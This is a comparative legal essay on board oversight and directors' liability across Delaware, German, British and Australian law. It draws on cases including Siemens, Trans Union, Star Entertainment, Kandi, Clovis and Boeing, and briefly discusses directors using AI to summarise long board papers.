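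A board should keep a record of using whichever system it chooses. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their safety oversight in records they can give to shareholders who demand them. Blue Bell's minutes mentioned food safety only once before the recall, and the shareholder based his case on the lack of other mentions.

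### Germany's duty to detect threats early

German and British rule-makers have set out reporting duties in written rules, while Delaware's judges developed theirs through lawsuits. A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the management board's members. Section 91(2) of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to set up a monitoring system that detects early any developments that threaten the company's survival.

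That wording covers only threats to the company's existence, but a 2013 judgment from Munich dealt with a failure that the engineering group Siemens survived. Siemens employees had paid bribes from hidden funds and through sham consultancy contracts. The management board was repeatedly told about this and reorganised its compliance system in 2004, but the bribery continued. Mondaq's *The responsibility of managing directors* puts the resulting fines and penalties at about €1.2 billion.

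Siemens then pursued claims against its former directors, which the supervisory board of a German company can do without waiting for a takeover or a liquidator. Nine settled. According to Siemens, it sued the two who would not, including Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, the former finance chief. The Munich court ordered him to pay €15 million. According to TQG's *Trends*, €12.85 million of this was for the lawyers who investigated the bribery and €2.15 million was for a payment under an allegedly invalid consultancy agreement.

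According to Freshfields' *Compliance duties on German boards* (2023), the Neubürger judgment makes the whole management board responsible for a working compliance system and for keeping fully up to date on any incidents. The board may delegate the work but must supervise it. Each member must also ensure that the board adopts such a system, so Neubürger could not leave the matter to a colleague. How elaborate the system must be depends on the company's type and size, the regulations it faces, the countries it works in and its past incidents.

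Hoffmann-Theinert (2014), in *Schadensersatzpflicht des Vorstandes*, links this duty to section 91(2), reasoning that a company must detect and stop breaches of the law that could threaten its survival. Siemens was large and survived, which shows how broadly judges may read "could". Neubürger appealed, but the parties settled, so Germany's highest civil court never ruled on the €15 million award.

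German directors face a stricter test than Delaware's in two respects. The Munich court held that an inadequate system is itself a breach of duty, whereas a Delaware plaintiff has to show that the board made hardly any effort to set one up. German law also requires the director to prove that he took proper care. Schulenburg reports in *Increased liability for board members* that the same Munich court confirmed in 2024 that this burden of proof also falls on former directors, in a case about Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in 2020. In Delaware, Siemens' 2004 reorganisation would probably have defeated a claim that the board had no system, leaving shareholders to prove that the directors knowingly ignored the warnings that followed.

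Parliament also responded to Wirecard's collapse by adding section 91(3), which since 2021 has required the management board of a listed company to have an appropriate and effective system of internal control and risk management. The section does not specify what such a system must contain, so German lawyers still turn to the Siemens judgment for the details.

### Britain's declaration on material controls

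The UK Corporate Governance Code does not create a claim for damages. PwC's *Provision 29* explains that companies in the main listing categories must comply with the Code's provisions or explain publicly why they have not. Under the 2018 version, boards had to report each year that they had reviewed their risk management and internal controls. The new Provision 29 adds a declaration on whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It covers operational, reporting and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so it is wider than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which American companies assess their financial reporting controls. The board must also describe any material control that has not worked and what it is doing about it.

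No company has yet had to publish such a declaration. Provision 29 applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the first declarations will appear in 2027, according to the *Provision 29 Mythbuster* from the Financial Reporting Council, the regulator that writes the Code. Grant Thornton's *Provision 29* found that 45% of the companies in its 2025 review had so far only partly met the spirit of the provision.

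A declaration at the balance sheet date can miss a control that failed in March but worked again by December. The FRC expects boards to report on issues from the whole year that have become public, but a company could stay silent about a failure that it fixed before the year end and that never became public. Boards must also decide which controls are material. Grant Thornton describes these as the controls that matter most to investors' decisions, so a board using that description might leave out a control whose failure would mainly hurt other people.

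Even so, an annual declaration would have made a difference at a company like Blue Bell, which the Code did not cover. After ten positive tests in 2014, its directors would have had to ask at the end of the year whether the hygiene controls were working. A British director who approved a declaration without asking how the controls had been tested might well face a claim under section 174, for much the same reason that Centro's directors lost their case over the company's accounts.

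## Questioning board papers and relying on management

A director who asks whether a control works usually gets the answer from the managers who run it. No board can check everything for itself, so company law lets directors rely on managers and experts within limits. Australia and Delaware set those limits by statute.

### When a director may rely on others

Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act covers information or advice from:

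- an employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent on the subject;
- a professional adviser or expert, on matters that the director reasonably believes to be within that person's competence;
- another director or officer, on matters within their authority;
- a board committee on which the director did not sit, on matters within its authority.

If a director relies on information or advice in good faith, after making an independent assessment that takes account of the company's complexity and what he knows about it, a court will presume that the reliance was reasonable unless the person suing him proves otherwise. The assessment requires him to ask whether the answer fits what he already knows, but not to redo the work. Centro's directors missed this step when they accepted accounts that did not match the loans they knew about.

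Delaware law requires less of directors. Under section 141(e) of the state's General Corporation Law, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection extends to outside experts if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over the severance pay of Disney's former president, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to defeat this protection, such as showing that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

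English statute has no equivalent to section 189 or section 141(e), so English judges apply the Barings propositions on delegation. Neither section protects an officer who is not a director, although officers write most of what directors rely on.

### AWA's hidden losses

*AWA Ltd v Daniels* (1992) shows how far Australian judges once allowed directors to rely on management. AWA, an electronics company, dealt in foreign currency to protect itself against changes in the cost of its imports. Andrew Koval, the young manager in charge, appeared to be making large profits but was losing heavily. He hid the losses partly by borrowing from banks in AWA's name without authority. AWA lost A$49.8 million. Its auditors had told managers about poor records and weak controls, but the non-executive directors did not hear of it.

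AWA sued its auditors, who argued that the company's own directors had been careless. Chief Judge Rogers found the chief executive, who also chaired the board, negligent but cleared the non-executives. In his view, directors could trust managers unless the warning signs were "so plain, so manifest and so simple of appreciation" that nobody with any prudence would have trusted those managers.

In 1995 the appeal judges upheld the non-executives' victory but raised the standard, drawing partly on the New Jersey judgment against Mrs Pritchard's estate. They held that directors must take reasonable steps to put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management. Australian law is now stricter about reliance than Rogers was. According to A&O Shearman's *ASIC v Bekier*, directors may rely on managers without checking unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, of facts that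 make this unreasonable. A director who never looked was unlikely to come across the plain warning that Rogers's test required, but the present test also counts facts he would have found with ordinary care.

AWA's board might have asked why a programme meant to reduce risk was earning so much, a question Barings' directors failed to ask about Leeson a few years later.

### The $55 price

Trans Union's board had no valuation of the company it was selling, although nobody hid anything. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive, who was close to retirement, suggested a price of $55 a share to the investor Jay Pritzker, when the shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had tested this price by asking the company's controller whether a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay it from Trans Union's cash flow. That calculation shows what a buyer can afford,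 which may be well below what the company is worth.

Van Gorkom presented the deal to the board in about twenty minutes, with no written summary. The finance chief, Donald Romans, told the directors that $55 was at the low end of the fair price range and that he had not tried to value the company. No director asked Romans why he put the price at the low end, or asked Van Gorkom how he had arrived at it.

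When shareholders sued, the directors invoked section 141(e). The Delaware Supreme Court held that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify because he hardly knew the terms of the agreement he was describing, and Romans's remark did not because he had done no valuation. A few reasonable questions to either man would have revealed this.

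Two of the five judges dissented, arguing that these were experienced directors who knew the company well. Daniel Fischel, a law professor, called the ruling one of the worst in the history of corporate law. Shareholders received nearly 50% more than the market price, but this supports the criticism less than it seems to, because Trans Union's own management had long believed that the market undervalued the shares. The case settled for $23.5 million.

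### What Star's managers knew and what the board heard

Star's directors received far more written material than Trans Union's. The casino group's trouble began with junkets, promoters who bring wealthy gamblers to a casino. The largest was Suncity, run by Alvin Chau. Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

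In May 2018 the accounting firm KPMG reported on Star's defences against money laundering. It rated the risk as high and found that Star had no documented method for assessing the risk from junkets, according to HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026). Star also did not ask where junket operators and their backers got their money. The non-executives saw only a summary that left out these deficiencies, and management told them it had agreed an action for each recommendation.

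The chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had the main KPMG report by 10 July and read it. By 16 August, when the board's audit committee met, he also knew that Star had accepted the findings as correct. Lee (2026) explains in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* that a reasonable chief executive would by then have told the board what Star knew about the background and wealth of Chau and another junket operator, Mr Qin. He would also have recommended suspending business with both until the board was satisfied.

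Suncity had its own gaming room, Salon 95, at Star's Sydney casino. Cash arrived at the service desk in blue cooler bags, and junket staff hid under blankets to avoid the cameras, according to Michael West Media's *Ex-Star boss in breach over 'dysfunctional' culture* (2026). An email in May 2018 alerted Bekier to improper cash dealing in the room. Star sent a warning letter, wrote rules for the desk and asked its general counsel, Paula Martin, to visit. Yet the papers for the board's July meeting mentioned the subject only in Bekier's report from May.

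In June 2019 Martin received a Hong Kong Jockey Club report stating that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises". Newspapers then alleged that organised crime groups were operating at Crown, a rival casino, and named Suncity. When *The Age* asked Bekier that August why Star was still using Suncity, he replied, "Why not?" Star's board asked for information about the Crown allegations. A member of Martin's team drafted a paper that covered Suncity and Chau, but HSF Kramer reports that Martin removed that material before the paper reached the directors.

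The other failure concerned Star's answers to National Australia Bank. China UnionPay, a card network, did not allow customers to use its cards to withdraw money for gambling. Star let them do so through the bank's terminals, and they withdrew over A$900 million between 2013 and 2019. When the bank asked what customers were buying, Star described hotels, restaurants and other entertainment, and did not mention gambling. Harry Theodore, then the finance chief, had asked for "gaming facilities" to be changed to "world-class entertainment facilities" in a document sent with the reply. Martin reviewed the draft email of 7 November 2019 and answered that it looked "ok", although she knew it was false.

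Bekier had no part in that email. But in March 2020 he received a warning letter from the bank, which recorded that the transactions had no gambling component. He accepted in court that he knew this was untrue. He did not ask to see what Star had told the bank, and Martin did not tell the board.

### Why the chief executive and general counsel were liable

*ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) reports that ASIC proved four of its seven allegations against Bekier and all three against Martin. The proven claims against Bekier concerned what he had failed to pass on or look into. ASIC did not prove its claims about his approval of more credit for the junkets and Star's dealings with Qin.

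Bekier's job included making sure that the board knew about serious legal, financial and reputational risks, and he was its main source of information about the business. Martin's position was more arguable, and she offered several defences:

- She reported to the chief executive, so telling the board was his job.
- She was an officer only as company secretary, not as general counsel.
- She read only the emails addressed to her, and not those she was copied into.
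- The board's request for information about Crown set the limits of what she had to report.

Justice Lee rejected all of the company lawyer's arguments. Her client was the company, and she could have raised the matter herself because she attended board meetings and met the chairman every week. He followed an earlier High Court decision and held that one person's duties cannot be split between job titles. An officer with legal training should also expect directors without it to rely on her to notice legal risks.

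ASIC argued that Martin should have stopped the junket business, or at least recommended that the board stop it. Lee held that a general counsel has no authority to make such management decisions and need not recommend them, but that Martin had to give the board the facts and clear advice about what they meant. Bekier, who ran the business, should also have recommended suspending it.

A Delaware court adopted a comparable rule in 2023. Shareholders of McDonald's alleged that David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, had ignored complaints of sexual harassment and had harassed staff himself. He argued that only directors owe the oversight duty. Vice Chancellor Laster disagreed because a board can do its job only if officers bring it information. Officers must therefore try in good faith to set up reporting within their own area, and must report upwards any red flags, meaning warnings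 so clear that ignoring them is itself a fault. A head of human resources need not monitor the accounts, but Laster thought an especially grave warning might oblige an officer to report a problem in another department.

A shareholder who relies on the McDonald's rule must still show bad faith. Lee required only a failure to take reasonable care, and he did not find that either executive had acted for personal gain. Laster later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded once they knew of the problem.

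### Penalties and appeals

| Star executive | How the case ended | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Lost at trial | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, general counsel and later chief legal and risk officer | Lost at trial | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, head of the casinos | Admitted breaches | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, finance chief | Admitted a breach | A$60,000 | 9 months |

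ASIC had asked for A$1.3 million from Bekier and A$1.1 million from Martin. Lee set lower sums in June 2026, mainly because ASIC had already agreed to what he called generous terms with Hawkins and Theodore for comparable conduct, and too wide a gap would have been irrational. Martin's ban is longer than Bekier's because she did not oppose the seven years ASIC sought. In Lee's view, neither had shown that they understood why their conduct was wrong.

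Bekier and Martin both appealed on 14 July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). Martin disputes that a reasonable officer in her position had to inform the board. Neilson's *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (2026) reports that Bekier's eleven grounds include a challenge to the finding that he should have asked for all of Star's correspondence with the bank. In August Martin had her penalty stayed until the appeal is over, according to Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*. The rules for general counsel could therefore still change.

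### Why the non-executives were not liable

ASIC argued that the executives had withheld information from the board, and also that the seven non-executives should have seen the danger anyway. Both can be true, but the non-executives could not be blamed for ignoring documents they had not been given, so the more documents ASIC showed had been withheld, the weaker its case against the board became. Lee acknowledged this tension.

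ASIC's main example was a pair of circular resolutions, which directors each approve in writing without a meeting. The non-executives used them to raise the credit limits of Qin and Chau in November 2017 and February 2018. ASIC said they should have asked then whether Star should be dealing with such people at all.

Lee thought that a reasonable non-executive could treat these as decisions about whether two long-standing customers would pay. A report for the state casino regulator had found Star's junket controls adequate in 2016, and a review by AUSTRAC, the federal agency that polices money laundering, had gone well in 2017. He thought directors could assume that managers were still handling the customers' backgrounds and would tell them if anything was wrong. He said ASIC's case was "clouded by hindsight". According to GGRAsia, Chau was arrested in Macau in late 2021, more than three years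 after the directors approved his credit.

The directors did receive one warning. After the first resolution, a director asked for a paper on Qin, which was included in the December 2017 board pack (the papers sent to directors before a meeting). An appendix recorded that Chinese authorities had reportedly detained him in 2012 over alleged money laundering, but the pack was 235 pages long and the paper itself did not mention the entry. Star had already approved the credit by then.

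None of the non-executives gave evidence, and Lee said the result had vindicated that choice. He was still unimpressed by the minutes, which showed little "sustained scrutiny or insistence upon explanation", according to the judgment as quoted in LSJ. In his penalty decision he warned against reading the result as approval of how the board had worked, and he linked the result to how ASIC had pleaded its case. A better-framed claim might therefore succeed against a similar board. ASIC is not appealing, so no higher court will review that part of the ruling.

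Ordinary care requires directors to ask questions once they have reason to doubt their information, even though the result in Star could seem to reward incuriosity. If the non-executives had demanded the full KPMG report, they would have had to act on it. After Star, it is still hard to predict how much reason for doubt is enough, particularly at a casino, where Lee thought directors needed to be unusually vigilant.

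### Oversized board packs and AI summaries

At two minutes a page, a director would need nearly eight hours to read Star's December 2017 pack. Lee accepted that "no rational person can evaluate all this material meaningfully in the time available". Some of Star's papers arrived moments before the day's meetings began. Directors read what looks central, skim the rest and trust that somebody would have flagged anything alarming. Managers have a reason to overfill the pack, because including everything protects them. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care* quotes Lee's remark that they may "chuck in everything".

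Lee nevertheless held that the length of a pack does not excuse a director from knowing what is in it. Boards decide what they receive, so they should insist on shorter papers that arrive earlier. But managers can leave out a crucial finding when they shorten a paper, as happened with KPMG's report. A board that asks for shorter papers therefore needs a rule about what every summary must include, such as any finding that a control does not work.

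Directors could use an AI model to summarise a long board pack. Lee discussed AI in the Star case, although the case did not involve it, because directors may already be using it informally. He thought that technology could help directors understand the papers without replacing human judgment, and that they must still read the papers themselves. Directors who use AI should do so under a formal board policy, not "in the shadows".

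In 2026, Australian law firms drew somewhat different advice from these remarks. HSF Kramer stresses personal reading, while Ashurst focuses on formal policies and openness about AI use. Corrs Chambers Westgarth gives more weight to Lee's point that directors need information they can digest "by whatever means are adopted", which leaves more room for AI.

An AI model told to list everything adverse about any customer in Star's board papers would probably have found the entry about Qin's detention, which a tired director could easily miss. A model asked only for the main points might well have dropped it, as the paper's own author had. Neither could have found KPMG's criticisms of the junket controls, because they were not in the pack. AI summaries help directors get through long papers, but they can include what management left out only if the board also gives the model the underlying reports.

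The reliance statutes are hard to apply to AI. Section 189 covers information from employees, advisers, officers and committees, and a chatbot is none of these. A director who relied on one instead of reading the board papers would also struggle to show that they had assessed the papers independently. Section 141(e) similarly refers to the company's own people and to any "other person" with expertise. No court seems to have decided whether either section can cover an AI model's output.

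Directors can more easily defend relying on a report that a finance officer drafts with AI and then signs, because they are relying on the officer. They have to believe on reasonable grounds that the officer is competent, and for that they now need some idea of how the officer checks the model's work. If the officer cannot explain a figure in her paper, the board has a reason to stop relying on the paper.

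### Questions that test a board paper

Directors cannot ask every question about every board paper. Questioning matters most when the board has to make a decision, or when the paper's subject could lead to a death or the loss of the company's licence.

- Is this the original report or a summary, and who wrote the summary? Star's non-executives could have asked for KPMG's full findings. Managers should be able to produce the original the same day.
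- What question does this figure answer? The $55 price was what a buyer could finance, and Trans Union's directors took it for what the company was worth.
- Who has checked the numbers, other than the people whose results they report?
- What did earlier drafts contain that this one does not? It is an awkward thing to ask, but at Star the honest answer would have been Suncity.
- Which of the agreed actions are complete, and what evidence is there? "Management has agreed actions" describes an intention.
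- Why must the board decide today? No emergency forced Trans Union's directors to sell the company in two hours.
- Which parts did an AI model write or condense, and who compared them with the source?

Directors also need the minutes to record their questions. One weakness in Bekier's business judgment defence was that the minutes recorded no decision to keep dealing with Suncity. A line or two giving the question, the answer and any promise to report back by a certain date is enough to show a court that the directors engaged with the paper.

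## Telling a warning sign from an ordinary risk, and acting on it

A board that asks good questions will hear about more problems than it can deal with itself. Managers can handle most of them, but a few are warnings that the directors have to act on. Delaware judges call these warnings red flags and apply a strict standard for what counts as one.

### What makes a warning a red flag

On 13 August 2026 Zurn dismissed a second shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors and drew the earlier rulings together. On Zurn's reading of them, shareholders have to show four things:

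- The warning showed that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm, clearly enough that the need to act was obvious.
- It reached the directors, and did not stop with their managers.
- The misconduct it pointed to resembled what later caused the harm.
- The directors consciously ignored it.

Conscious disregard is the hardest to show. Yim, Cohen and colleagues write in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that this is the main reason Delaware judges have historically dismissed almost all oversight claims before trial. Judges presume that directors respond to a warning in good faith. A board that tried a remedy has not ignored the problem, even if the remedy failed and a better one existed.

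This test determines when directors' inaction becomes disloyalty. A sensible board should act sooner, because by then the company may already be breaking the law.

Directors usually ask the judge to dismiss the claim at the pleading stage, before either side has presented evidence. The judge takes the shareholders' specific allegations as true and asks whether at least half of the current directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. If not, the board still decides whether the company sues. The boards of Kandi, Clovis and AmerisourceBergen all lost at this stage, which meant only that the cases could continue.

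### Kandi, Clovis and AmerisourceBergen

Kandi Technologies made parts for electric vehicles in Jinhua, China, and listed its shares in the United States. In March 2014 it admitted that it had weak controls over related-party transactions, which are deals with people or businesses connected to the company's insiders. Its head of internal audit had been reporting to the chief executive, Xiaoming Hu, instead of to the audit committee. Kandi promised to fix this.

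According to *Hughes v. Hu* (Laster, 2020), the audit committee then held five meetings between May 2014 and August 2016, which lasted three and three-quarter hours in total. The March 2016 meeting, the first for a year, took thirty minutes. Managers told the committee that Kandi's deals with a car sales company, in which Hu owned a stake, mainly involved batteries. Two weeks later, after Kandi had filed its annual report, the committee approved $42 million of these deals in writing. It also let managers decide when to replace the outside auditor, a firm that had no other clients.

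In November 2016 Kandi disclosed nearly $10 million of dealings with a business owned by Hu's son. The following March it announced that it had to restate almost three years of accounts. The directors argued that Kandi had an audit committee, an internal audit department, a code of ethics and an outside auditor. Laster replied that directors may rely on managers but may not defer to them blindly, and he inferred that this board had never set up any monitoring of its own. The restatement had not changed Kandi's net income, but he held that the cost of correcting the accounts and defending lawsuits was enough loss for the claim to proceed. The case was still going in November 2024, when the Delaware Supreme Court (2024) considered an early appeal.

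Clovis Oncology's directors paid much closer attention to their company's main risk. Clovis had no products on the market in 2014, and its prospects rested largely on Roci, a lung cancer drug it was developing in a race against AstraZeneca's Tagrisso. The key figure in Roci's trial was the share of patients whose tumours shrank, and the trial's rules counted a patient only if a second scan confirmed the shrinkage.

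In June 2014 the Clovis board saw a response rate of 58%. Managers said the figure would improve as patients had their second and third scans, which meant that it included unconfirmed responses. A later slide was labeled "Unconfirmed", and in December directors received a report that the rate could fall below 50%. Clovis kept publishing figures of about 60%. In July 2015 it raised more than $316 million by selling shares, and the prospectus, which every director had signed, repeated the 60% figure. In November Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28% to 34%, and its shares immediately fell by 70%.

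These are the facts as the shareholders alleged them. Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, thought it reasonable to infer that a board of experts understood the slides in front of it. The rule was simple, the regulator would accept only confirmed responses, and the company depended on the drug. He doubted that the shareholders could prove what losses the board's inaction had caused, because Roci may not have worked, and oversight would not have changed that.

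AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, had warnings from outside the company. A pharmacy subsidiary repackaged cancer drugs from single-dose vials into syringes for doctors. Shareholders alleged that it illegally pooled the drugs left over in the vials, in unsanitary conditions, and sold them as extra syringes. A former executive had filed a whistleblower lawsuit, and federal investigators had served a search warrant and a subpoena. The shareholders said the board did nothing about the lawsuit or the investigation. A subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2017, and the company paid more than $875 million in penalties and fines, according to Berman Tabacco's *AmerisourceBergen Corp. Derivative Litigation*, a page by lawyers for the shareholders.

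In August 2020 Vice Chancellor Glasscock allowed the claim, *Teamsters v. Chou*, to go ahead. National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims* reports that he found the allegations supported an inference that directors and officers had consciously disregarded red flags. The company then appointed a committee to investigate whether the lawsuit was in the company's interests. The committee, which ended up with a single independent member, concluded that most of the board had not breached their duties. Glasscock (2023), in *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou*, examined the investigation closely, found its conclusions reasonable and dismissed the case. The 2020 ruling is still a useful guide to what counts as a red flag, but it is not evidence that these directors ignored one.

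### Boeing's missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries and the aircraft landed safely. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage, had delivered it with faulty rivets. To replace the rivets, Boeing's workers took out the four bolts that held the plug and never put them back. Nobody working that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the finished work.

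The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Its audit listed 97 alleged breaches of its rules, including quality-control failures at both Boeing and Spirit. Shareholders, who had sued successfully after the two crashes, sued again.

This time Boeing had the reporting system it had built after the crashes, which included a safety committee, regular board discussions and 24-hour incident reports. The committee received a register of safety risks, reports on recent incidents and their causes, and figures on how often workers had to repair faulty work. The audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks.

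The shareholders could therefore hardly argue that the board had no information. Instead they argued that it had ignored dozens of red flags, citing 95 pages of extracts from three years of board and committee papers. Zurn agreed with the directors' lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and thought the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

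### Why the court saw "yellow flags"

Zurn went through the alleged warnings in groups and rejected each group for a different reason.

| What the board heard about | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced staff, defects in Spirit's parts, repairs to faulty work, and jobs done out of sequence | These were business risks, not signs of illegality |
| Letters and formal actions from the FAA | The shareholders did not show that the board knew what they concerned |
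| Workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete | Managers were working on the problem and told the board so |
| Debris left in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against staff who do certification work for the FAA | The shareholders did not connect them to the door plug |

The shareholders' strongest evidence concerned certification. Boeing relies on complete manufacturing records to certify that an aircraft is fit to fly, and workers "stamp" each required step when it is done. The 2022 compliance report described false or mistaken stamping as part of a high-priority risk, and listed an analysis of its causes, new compulsory training and simpler instructions as responses. A year later managers reported that the problem had been steady since 2021 and that their work had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". They put much of the problem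 down to employees' confusion about the process, and told the board they had increased training. Zurn concluded that managers were dealing with the risk step by step and that the reports did not require the board itself to intervene.

She also did not accept that the board had shown bad faith by approving production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. The shareholders relied on a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to save money. Boeing's targets broke no law, and managers had delayed them when problems arose, for example by moving a target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. The board had also agreed in October 2023 to put $100 million into Spirit.

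Each of these answers follows earlier rulings, but together they produce an awkward result. The door plug blew off after inexperienced workers repaired a supplier's defect and left no record. The board had heard about the inexperienced workers, the supplier's defects and the repairs, but Zurn set all of that aside as business risk. Many of the reports that did concern compliance failed as warning signs because they had too little to do with the accident. A board can therefore hear about both the causes of an accident and broken rules without either counting as a warning sign.

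The FAA letters raise a different difficulty. Directors knew that the regulator had taken formal action against the company, but nobody could show that they knew why, which helped their defence. The Delaware rule gives directors little legal reason to inquire. In Australia, where the test includes what a director would have discovered with ordinary care, a judge would probably ask why no director had inquired.

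Still, the ruling is right that a long list of reported problems does not prove bad faith. If it did, managers and lawyers would advise boards to ask for shorter lists, and directors at another company like Blue Bell would again hear nothing about listeria. Nelles, Traps and colleagues make a similar point in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* about reports showing that a system works, although they represented Boeing and its directors in the case.

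It is harder to say how long a board may accept that managers are working on a breach of the rules. Yim and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank, *Brewer v. Turner*. On these two rulings, the reason for a delay matters more than its length. The Regions directors had not ignored the problem, but Chancellor McCormick let the claim continue because they had taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice and she could infer that they wanted time to replace the income from it. Boeing's certification problem had lasted longer, but nobody alleged that the board had kept it going for money.

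McCormick also accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none was strong enough alone. Zurn considered Boeing's warnings group by group. Yim and colleagues read her decision as a return to a narrower view of directors' liability, though they accept that the facts of the two cases differ.

### Business risk and legal risk

Delaware's distinction between business risk and legal risk goes back to a lawsuit against Citigroup's directors. Shareholders said the board had ignored public signs of trouble in the housing market before the bank lost money on subprime mortgages. In 2009 the Court of Chancery answered that judges looking back can almost never tell whether directors evaluated a risk properly. But no company may break the law, so a judge can ask whether directors knew of a violation without judging whether their strategy was wise.

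Glasscock applied the same reasoning to SolarWinds in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Hackers had broken into the software company's systems and used its updates to reach its customers, who included US government agencies. According to the shareholders, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack became public. Glasscock held that how much to spend on protection against criminals is a business decision unless a law or regulation sets the level. He noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine an extreme case in which it might be justified. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

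Blue Bell's directors had been just as silent about listeria as SolarWinds' directors had been about cybersecurity, yet the claim against Blue Bell's directors survived. Each risk was central to its company's business, but food safety was regulated in detail, while the security of SolarWinds' software mostly was not.

A board does not directly benefit from calling a danger a business matter, because the judge decides whether it is one. Describing its response rate as a scientific judgment could not help Clovis, since the trial's rules and the regulator's requirements governed that rate. Slights held that a company whose central product is heavily regulated must oversee compliance more rigorously than other companies.

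The indirect effect is more worrying. Most serious hazards have both an operational side and a legal one, and the people who write board papers choose which to describe. They might describe the same work with a business metric, "Repairs increased by 2.4%", or with a report of illegality, "We may be delivering aircraft without the records that the FAA requires". A company whose lawyers understand the case law has a reason to prefer the first wording, which makes the danger easier for its directors to overlook.

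The distinction also depends on how quickly legislators act. A new hazard that no statute yet covers will usually count as a business risk, however many people it could kill. But Zurn quotes one formula under which a red flag may show that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and another under which the ignored risk must be an obvious and material legal violation. The two conflict where a danger is grave but lawful. Zurn did not have to choose between them, because she found neither kind of red flag in Boeing's papers.

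### Silicon Valley Bank

Interest-rate risk is clearly a business risk, yet directors of a failed American bank can be sued over it. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed in March 2023.

In January 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US deposit insurer, sued six of the bank's former officers and eleven former directors in a federal court in California. It alleged that they had let the bank take on too many long-dated bonds and remove its protection against rising interest rates. It also objected to a $294 million dividend the bank paid to its parent company a few months before the collapse.

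The FDIC sued as receiver, having taken over the failed bank's legal claims. Under federal banking law it can recover damages from a bank's directors for gross negligence, even where state law would excuse them. It therefore does not need to prove that they knowingly neglected their duties, and the line between business and legal risk matters much less. The FDIC still has to overcome the argument that the directors made an honest bet on interest rates and lost, but the judge can consider how carelessly they made it. Delaware law largely prevents shareholders from raising that question when a company's charter contains an exculpation clause.

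Congress had a particular reason to treat banks this way, because the deposit insurance fund pays for their failures. The same argument could apply to any business whose collapse or accidents would mainly harm outsiders.

### What to do after a warning

Directors who receive a serious warning seldom know whether a judge would call it a red flag or a yellow one, and they should not wait to find out. Yim and colleagues advise prompt action, particularly when a breach is long-running, involves repeated violations or threatens life or health. The board may need to stop the activity while managers look for a permanent solution. Clovis, for example, could have stopped publishing its response rate until it had the results of the second scans.

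Then one named executive should become responsible for fixing the problem. AmerisourceBergen had a compliance committee, an ethics committee, an internal audit department and a regulatory affairs department, with reporting lines to the audit committee or the general counsel. In a structure like that, every office can receive a warning without anyone being responsible for acting on it. The executive needs authority over the people and money involved, and a board committee should know that it is supervising that executive.

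The owner also needs a deadline and a target specific enough to show whether the plan has failed. Boeing's managers gave their board a list of activities for the certification problem, such as training and better data displays, and a year later reported no clear improvement. In 2022 the board could, for example, have asked for the number of wrongly stamped steps to fall by half within twelve months, and decided at the same meeting what would happen otherwise, perhaps an outside review or slower production. Agreeing the consequence early helps because nobody yet has to admit that the first plan failed.

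Someone other than the person responsible for a fix should check whether it worked. Kandi promised in March 2014 to repair its controls and declared them effective as of 30 September. Three years later it admitted that it lacked enough expertise to disclose related-party transactions properly. An internal auditor might have found the problem much sooner by tracing who was on the other side of twenty of the company's largest deals. Likewise, a check on stamping should compare records with finished aircraft, since attendance at a training course is little evidence that staff stamp work correctly.

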